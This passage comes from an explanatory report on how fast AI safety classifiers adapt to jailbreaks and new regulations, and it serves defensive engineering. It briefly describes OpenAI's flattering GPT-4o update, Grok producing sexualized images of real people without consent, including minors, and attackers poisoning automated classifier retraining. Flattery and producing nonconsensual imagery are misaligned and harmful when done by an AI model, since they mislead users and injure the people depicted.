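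The revision used mistakes from the same messages it was tested on, which could have inflated its score. Pal and colleagues checked this by revising the list on one half of the messages and testing it on the other. Accuracy still rose, from 92.4% to 96.0%. When they revised the list again, using thirds instead of halves, the share of unwanted messages let through fell from 5.1% to 2.7%, but wrongful blocks rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. With about 335 legitimate messages in each third, that is a rise from roughly nine wrongful blocks to 13, which could easily be chance.

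Uber reports that in live use the guardrail wrongly blocks under 1% of messages and wrongly allows under 2%, but doesn't say how many messages these figures are based on. The system also rejects 2.1% of prompts for being too long before the guardrail checks them, and the published false-positive rate doesn't appear to include these. If those users get no answer, the length limit turns away more people than the guardrail's mistaken blocks do.

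Response time affected Uber's choice of model. The model it chose let through 15% of general adversarial requests and had a median response time of 95 milliseconds. A slower model let through only 7%, but its median was 150 milliseconds. With better serving software, the chosen model answered 90% of calls within about 61 milliseconds at up to 50 requests a second. However, the slowest 1% of calls exceeded the 100-millisecond target at 30 requests a second, a problem that a test with little traffic would have missed.

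Pal and colleagues don't report how long an update takes from first draft to full release. Their results show that the process can produce better policies, but not how much it shortens the lag.

### Releasing in stages

Some faults appear only in live use, so it matters how many users have the new version when one appears. The table shows a possible 12-hour rollout for a service with ten million requests a day. The last column uses the 3/n formula to find the rarest fault that has a 95% chance of occurring at least once during each stage.

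| Share of traffic | Duration | Requests | Rarest fault likely to occur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 hour | 4,200 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 10% | 3 hours | 125,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| 50% | 8 hours | 1.7 million | 1 in 560,000 |

A staged release leaves some users without the fix for longer. For the phishing jailbreak that causes $544 of harm a day, this rollout allows at most $174 more harm than an immediate release would.

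Suppose the update has a fault that makes it refuse 5% of harmless requests. If the team released it to everyone and took three hours to notice, it would refuse 62,500 harmless requests, a loss of $6,250 at 10 cents each. If it ran on only 1% of traffic for an hour, it would refuse about 210, a loss of $21. The staged release is worthwhile if more than about one update in 36 has a fault this bad.

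Each hour of delay does more harm when a jailbreak is severe, but the team can shorten the rollout stages instead of skipping them. Ten minutes at 1% of traffic covers about 700 requests. The faulty update would refuse 35 of them, enough for the team to notice.

### CrowdStrike's content update

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike learned the value of releasing updates in stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated its protection program. New versions of the program went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. "Rapid Response Content", which tells the program what suspicious behaviour to look for, went out without these stages. This content played much the same part as pattern rules in an AI safeguard.

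On July 19, 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released a faulty content update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the content, which could refer to 21 pieces of information, and the program, which supplied only 20. In earlier tests and releases, the 21st entry was a wildcard that accepted any value, so the program never tried to read the 21st piece. The July update was the first to specify a value for that entry, so the program tried to read information that wasn't there, and Windows crashed. An automated check had approved the update because it was also written as if there were 21 pieces.

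CrowdStrike had relied on that check and on the success of four earlier updates of the same type. None of them had used the part that failed, so their success was no evidence that it worked. Likewise, when an update adds a new kind of rule to an AI safeguard, passing all the old tests doesn't show that the new rule works.

If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of computers first and stopped when those crashed, about 85,000 devices would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since started releasing content updates to a small group first, then in wider stages with a waiting period after each, and it lets customers choose when and where to install them.

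Withdrawing the update didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. It took until July 29 for about 99% of the Windows machines to come back online. An AI safeguard that runs on the developer's own servers is easier to restore, and a user it wrongly refused can ask again. But restoring the old version can't take back a harmful answer that a faulty update let through.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

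OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 on a small group of users, who liked it, but the test didn't measure flattery. OpenAI reports that its offline tests also looked good, although none specifically tracked flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because of the positive results from users.

The release took two days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A slower release would have reached fewer of them at first, but it wouldn't have revealed the problem if OpenAI had kept looking at the same figures.

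A safeguard update can fail in the same way. If a new classifier misses more harm, fewer users see refusals, complaints fall and the figures from the first stage improve. The team therefore has to send known attacks to the new version during each stage.

OpenAI also found that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. A team that combines five fixes in one release should therefore test them together. OpenAI now treats concerns about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when they rest on a tester's judgement and the measured results look good. For a safeguard, that could mean letting an experienced tester stop a release for a day.

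Restoring an old safeguard lets the jailbreak that prompted the update work again, a drawback that restoring an old chatbot usually doesn't have. The team should therefore keep the stopgap ready until the new version has reached everyone and proved stable. It should also practise the restoration, since a plan that takes a day to carry out is of little use when the deadline for a critical jailbreak is six hours.

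### Human confirmation and corrupted training data

Fully automating the process would avoid waiting for people, but *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can feed bad training data to an automated retraining loop. The resulting classifier could refuse harmless requests or miss attacks, and the team might not notice for some time.

Having people confirm each threat adds little delay by comparison, about two hours at Sangfor. In that time, the phishing jailbreak causes $45 of harm without a stopgap and $9 with the pattern rule in place. If staff cost $100 an hour, their time costs $200, which is more than the harm from the delay. Confirmation is still worth the cost if it prevents one release in 30 from wrongly refusing 5% of harmless requests for three hours.

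The delay is longer when nobody is at work. A threat that arrives at 5 pm on Friday may wait 64 hours, until Monday morning, causing about $290 of harm with the pattern rule in place. For a more dangerous jailbreak, the team needs either someone on call at weekends or a broad block that stays in place until someone is available.

Even when a reported jailbreak is confirmed to be real, the training examples generated from it may be faulty, so people should also read a random sample of them. If they read 300 and find nothing wrong, probably fewer than 1% are faulty. A batch of 4,000 could still contain up to 40 bad examples, so the team also needs to run the tests on old attacks and harmless traffic, using data that the retraining loop can't alter.

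Uber limits the risk by restricting what the automated parts can do. Mistakes in live traffic can prompt an investigation but never change the active policy by themselves. A program suggests changes to a draft, but it can't alter the labels or approve its own suggestions. Uber also limits how many examples can come from one source, so a single user can't dominate the data.

A team that wants to automate part of its response should start with temporary rules, because removing a faulty rule ends its effect. A bad training example can do damage for much longer, especially in a system like Sangfor's, which reuses its training data in every later round.

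## Bringing in a new rule at short notice

On February 10, 2026, India announced new duties for online platforms and AI tools in MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026). MeitY is the country's IT ministry, and its rules took effect on February 20. A rule like this gives a team something a new jailbreak doesn't, a date to work towards. The adaptation lag for a rule starts on the day it takes effect, so a team that finishes early has none:

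lag = days of work − days of notice, or zero if the notice is longer.

If a change takes 21 days to make, 10 days' notice leaves an 11-day lag. The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a law against publishing intimate images without consent, gave platforms a year to set up a removal process, which should leave no lag.

In other ways, a rule is harder to handle than an attack. A law describes what it forbids in general terms, and the team may have no examples of violations, whereas a reported jailbreak shows exactly what got through. The law may also apply to the company in only one country, while the same safeguard serves every country. Preparing from a draft helps only if the final rule keeps the draft's requirements. TelecomLive's *Social media firms must remove ‘unlawful , hurtful’ content within three hours* reports that India's new three-hour limit for removing some content wasn't in the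 October 2025 draft, so companies had ten days to prepare.

### Duties to remove, prevent and report

The team should check what the deadline applies to before it changes anything. Some laws require platforms to remove published content, and others require developers to report incidents. A safeguard has to change mainly when a law requires an AI tool to stop producing something. India's rules include both removal and prevention duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports of critical safety incidents, such as injuries caused by a loss of control over a model.

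| Law | Duty | Deadline | In force from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take It Down Act (US) | Remove an intimate image published without consent | 48 hours after a valid request | May 19, 2026 |
| India's 2026 rules | Remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice | 3 hours, previously 36 | February 20, 2026 |
| India's 2026 rules | Remove nudity and similar content after a complaint | 2 hours, previously 24 | February 20, 2026 |
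| India's 2026 rules | Prevent AI tools from producing unlawful images, audio and video | Continuous | February 20, 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Report a critical safety incident | 15 days | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Report a critical safety incident | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

A platform can meet the US removal duty without a classifier. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image, states that it was published without consent and gives contact details. The platform must then remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies", which it can do by comparing files. According to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the Act covers services that provide a forum for user-generated content. The removal duty therefore covers a social network on which a chatbot posts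 publicly, but may not cover a chatbot that shows its images only to the person who asked for them.

Under this law, a platform that is still unsure about an image near the end of the 48 hours has a strong reason to remove it. Orrick gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation, so 20 late removals could cost more than $1 million. The Act also protects a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

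The deadlines also determine when people have to be at work. A platform that receives a US request at 5 pm on Friday has until 5 pm on Sunday to comply, so it needs weekend staff. If an Indian government notice arrives at the same time, the platform has until 8 pm that evening. The three hours start when the platform receives the notice, as the law firm Freshfields explains, so it also needs someone on duty at night.

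The reporting deadlines don't limit adaptation lag. A developer could file its report to California on the tenth day and leave the weakness open for another month. The prevention duty, however, applies from the first day. It requires "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from creating unlawful material, but doesn't specify how many times a measure can fail and still count as reasonable.

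### From the legal text to a release

Suppose a company offers an image-editing tool in many countries, including India. It could use the ten days as follows.

| Date | Step | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 10 | Read the legal text | A list of what it forbids, what it exempts and what is unclear |
| February 11 | Write a policy clause | One paragraph, including the exceptions |
| February 12–13 | Write borderline examples | 300 pairs of similar requests, one forbidden and one allowed |
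| February 14 | Set where the clause applies | A rule for deciding which users are in India |
| February 15–16 | Test | Rates of missed and wrongly blocked requests |
| February 17–19 | Release in stages | The clause in force for all users in India |
| From February 17 | Keep a record | The version that judged each request |

India's prevention duty applies to "synthetically generated information", which MeitY defines as audio or visual material that appears real and depicts a person or event. The list of forbidden material includes anything about preparing explosives, but a chatbot's written answer isn't audio or visual, so this duty doesn't seem to cover it. The definition also exempts routine editing in good faith, such as adjusting colours, as long as it doesn't change the meaning of the picture. The same text includes duties unrelated to blocking. For example, the tool has to label lawful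 synthetic images and embed a permanent identifier where technically feasible.

The policy clause has to turn the law into something a classifier can check. The law bans intimate images made without consent, but a classifier can't verify a user's claim that the person in a photo agreed. The clause could therefore block every request to make an identifiable person appear nude, whatever the user says about consent. This is broader than the legal ban, but an exception for claimed consent would let anyone get past the clause by lying.

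Borderline examples show whether the clause separates the right cases. A request to replace a colleague's clothes with underwear should be forbidden, and a request to remove the background from a swimwear advertisement should be allowed. A realistic picture of a politician in a swimsuit is harder to classify. It probably falls outside the US Act, which uses an older federal definition covering nudity and sexually explicit conduct, but India's list includes "vulgar" and "indecent" material, and false depictions of real people that are likely to deceive. A lawyer should decide such cases and write down the reason, because otherwise the people labelling examples will decide them inconsistently.

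Applying the clause only in India limits the damage from its mistakes. If the tool receives ten million harmless requests a day, a tenth of them from India, a clause that wrongly blocks 0.5% of them would block 5,000 a day if applied only in India and 50,000 if applied worldwide. The company needs a way to locate users, and should apply the stricter rule when it can't. If the law draws a distinction between users that the company can't check, the company has to treat everyone alike, as Anthropic did when an export-control order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5.

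The team may have no real violations to test with, so it has to rely on the written pairs. Someone other than the person who wrote the clause should write half of them, or the test will repeat that person's assumptions. The team can use ordinary traffic to find what the clause would wrongly block. A staged release has to finish before the rule takes effect in local time. In India, February 20 began at 18:30 UTC on February 19.

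The record should let the team answer questions months later. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the removal duty, tells platforms to be ready to demonstrate compliance and suggests giving every removal request a number that the victim can use to track it (FTC, 2026). A safeguard needs similar records. If a regulator asks in June why the tool produced a certain image on February 18, a list of release dates won't show which version checked the request, because two versions were running that day during the staged release. The tool has to store the version number with each verdict. For each version, the team should keep the legal text it was based on, the clause, the threshold, the countries covered and the exact times it was in force.

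### Three ways to add the rule

Blocking a feature or a region is the quickest way to comply. If the company has already built the switch, it could within an hour stop users in India from editing photos of people, and it would need no examples. But those users could then no longer remove a stranger from a holiday photo.

Changing a policy text takes longer because somebody has to write and test the clause. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that such changes take hours instead of weeks. Only a team whose classifier reads a policy with each request can use this option.

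Retraining needs the most preparation because a new rule comes without labelled examples. In Sangfor's gambling round, language models wrote most of the examples from 30 real ones, but for a new law people may have to invent those 30 too, and if they misread the law, the classifier will learn their mistake.

With ten days' notice, a team can combine the three approaches. It can add the clause to a policy-reading classifier and start retraining with the same borderline examples. If the clause fails its tests on February 16, the team can use a temporary rule to block the feature until the retrained classifier is ready.

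### Classifiers that read a written policy

The best-known classifiers of this kind are OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download. They have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Each writes out its reasoning about how the supplied policy applies to a text, then returns a label. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the team supplies its own categories, definitions and thresholds. The models accept only text, so the image tool could use them to check users' requests but not the finished pictures.

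OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models judged each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger model got 46.3% of texts right and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much stronger general model at the time. The test is strict because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of policies. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that applied each one correctly 92.6% of the time would score 46%.

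The written reasoning helps a reviewer understand why the model blocked something, but OpenAI warns that it can include invented content, such as policy language that isn't in the supplied policy. A team shouldn't give the reasoning to a regulator as the legal basis for a decision.

*SafePyramid*, a benchmark from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, tests whether a model can list every rule that a conversation violates, given a policy with 16 to 33 rules on average. At the simplest level, the rules are independent of each other. At the next level, some rules create exceptions to others or add conditions. At the hardest level, the researchers rewrote the policy around invented concepts so that a model couldn't rely on what it already knew. The table gives the share of conversations for which each model's list was exactly right.

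| Model and method | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The safeguard model's score on rules with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it judged one rule at a time and received each rule together with the parts of the policy that bear on it. A team can get some of the same benefit by writing each exception into the clause it modifies. Judging rules one at a time takes a lot of compute, though, because a policy with 29 rules needs 29 judgements per conversation.

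A team that only had to decide whether to block a conversation would see higher figures than these, because the average conversation violates about six rules and finding any one of them is enough. But when rules differ between countries, the team also needs to know which rule was violated. The hardest level is probably also harder than a real law, since a legislator would use familiar words such as "consent" and "nudity". Stronger models have come out since the test in June 2026 and may do better.

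The team can base the borderline examples on the models' typical mistakes. On independent rules, a common error was to match a keyword and ignore who said it or whether the speaker rejected it. On rules with exceptions, models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. So the team should write examples in which an exception nearly applies.

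Image classifiers have similar trouble with changing policies. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* proposes training a guardrail on one policy and testing it on others with different categories. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) adds a test that keeps the image the same and changes the policy so that the correct verdict flips. A model that has only learned which pictures look harmful will fail that test. One existing guardrail, SafeGuard-VL, scored 62.5 on one group of policies and 39.5 on another, whose definitions the researchers had kept out of their own training data.

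A policy-reading model can still be the better choice when the subject is unfamiliar. In *SafePro* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with a custom policy did much better than Qwen3Guard-8B, which has fixed categories. General models prompted to act as judges did better than both.

### The cost of reading the policy every time

In tests reported in *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-safeguard-20b took an average of 13.3 seconds per item on one A100 chip, while Qwen3Guard-8B took 0.33 seconds. At 13.3 seconds each, ten million requests a day would require about 1,500 chips. A real service would need fewer because each chip can process many requests at once, but the difference between the models would still be large.

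In its own internal version, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select which content the reasoning model checks. If they passed on 1% of ten million requests, the reasoning model would need about 15 chips instead of 1,500. In some cases, OpenAI also runs the reasoning model in the background after the user has received the answer, so the user doesn't have to wait for the check.

Both shortcuts can undo the advantage of a quick rule change. A small classifier trained before the new rule may not pass on the requests that the rule forbids, so the reasoning model never checks them. When the team edits the policy, it also has to widen that first check, for example by passing on every request to edit a photo of a person. Judging in the background suits a forum, which can delete a post a few seconds later, but a chatbot user may already have saved the picture by then.

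### BabelSafe and BabelGuard

Zhao and colleagues built a test of how well classifiers follow rules drawn from regulation, and a classifier meant to follow such rules faster. The test, BabelSafe, draws on 17 laws, drafts and official guidelines from 13 countries. GPT-5 read each document article by article in its original language and extracted what it forbids. It then split compound rules, merged duplicates and sorted the remaining rules into categories. The Chinese documents produced 157 rules and the Turkish draft law only 10.

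A team could use the same method to draft a first list of what a new law forbids. When the researchers repeated the extraction five times in five languages, 98.6% of the rules kept their meaning. That shows consistency, but a model could misread an article the same way every time. Legal professionals reviewed ten samples per language and rated the accuracy of the rules at 4.4 out of 5 on average. Many of the extracted rules concern how companies develop and deploy AI, such as a duty to monitor a system, and a team would have to separate those from rules about content.

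For each rule, language models wrote a request that breaks it and a closely matched one that doesn't. They then disguised the harmful requests as professional or bureaucratic enquiries, and wrote harmless lookalikes that mention the same forbidden subject for a legitimate purpose. People who judged a sample agreed with the dataset's labels 88% of the time on the plain requests, 83% on the disguised ones, and 73% on the AI answers, which the researchers had deliberately made borderline. A classifier's score on those answers so depends partly on whose reading of the rule counts as correct.

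The classifier, BabelGuard, comes in two sizes. The smaller gives only a verdict of safe or unsafe and takes about 0.06 seconds. The larger, BabelGuard-7B, can read a policy, name the rule violated and give a short explanation. It took 1.46 seconds on average, about a ninth of the time gpt-oss-safeguard-20b took. Because it generates several words in parallel, it was about 1.5 times as fast as a model of the same size and training that generates them one at a time.

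To simulate a change in the law, Zhao and colleagues removed a random 10% of the rules from the training data, along with every example of them. They trained BabelGuard-7B on the rest, then added the missing rules in a second stage. That stage mixed the new examples with about five old ones for each earlier rule, so that the model wouldn't forget the earlier rules. The table shows its errors on the held-back rules.

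| Stage of training | Plain harmful requests missed | Disguised harmful requests missed | Plain harmless requests blocked | Harmless lookalikes blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the second stage, without the rule's text | 35% | 44% | 16% | 6% |
| Before the second stage, with the rule's text | 23% | 28% | 9% | 4% |
| After the second stage, with the rule's text | 1% | 4% | 5% | 18% |

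Supplying the text of an unfamiliar rule reduced every kind of error without any training, which supports using a policy text as the quick fix. About a quarter of the harmful requests still went undetected. The second stage caught nearly all of these, but it also raised wrongful blocks of harmless lookalikes from 4% to 18%. A company that released this version would refuse nearly one in five people who asked about a forbidden subject for a good reason. F1 on disguised requests and their lookalikes still rose from 82 to 90.

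After the second stage, the model had an F1 of 97 on plain requests and 90 on disguised ones, for both old and new rules. The small sample of old examples apparently prevented serious forgetting. But the researchers don't compare the old rules' scores before and after the update, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. They also simulated only one change, so the experiment can't show whether such losses add up over repeated changes.

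BabelGuard was much weaker on the borderline AI answers, missing half of the harmful ones even after the second stage. This favours checking the user's request as well as the answer when enforcing a new rule.

The held-back rules came from the same documents as the rest, and the same templates produced their examples. The experiment therefore resembles amending a law the model already knows. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that judging content under an entirely new regulatory system, where a model must infer the policy's intent without earlier exposure, "remains an open problem". India isn't among their 13 countries, so its 2026 rules would make a good test of this.

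### The demands over Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter photos of women to show them in underwear or less. Some of the images showed minors. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Governments and regulators responded within days, mostly under laws already in force, so X had no period of notice.

| Date in 2026 | Demand or restriction |
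| --- | --- |
| January 2 | India's IT ministry gives X 72 hours to report what it has done about the images |
| January 5 | Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, gives X until January 9 to explain how it is protecting users |
| January 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| January 9 | X limits Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers |
| January 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
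| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| January 14 | X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit photos to show real people in revealing clothing, and that it will block the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal |
| January 16 | California's attorney general demands that xAI stop producing and distributing sexual images made without consent |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

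The 72-hour and four-day deadlines were for replying to the authorities. X could have met them without changing Grok, so meeting them would be a poor measure of adaptation lag. The first restriction came seven days after India's demand, and the announcement of a rule about the images themselves came 12 days after it.

The January 9 restriction limited which accounts could use the feature. It probably reduced the number of images and made users easier to identify, but subscribers could still make the same requests, and it didn't cover Grok's separate app. X could instead have switched off the editing of photos of people until it had a narrower rule. People making harmless edits would have lost the feature for a few days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok entirely, including its answers to ordinary questions.

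The January 14 rule banned one kind of edit everywhere and blocked the generation of similar images in some regions. The ban on edits covered "revealing clothing", which is far broader than the nudity and explicit conduct that count as an intimate image under the US Take It Down Act. The Act could offer victims only limited help in January because, although it already made publishing such images a crime, the duty to remove them within 48 hours didn't start until May.

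Reuters reported in early February that its reporters could still get sexualized images of real people from Grok after the new restrictions, even when they told it that the people hadn't consented. By that account, the lag continued after the January 14 announcement, and a team keeping a log of this case should have left the date of the fix blank.
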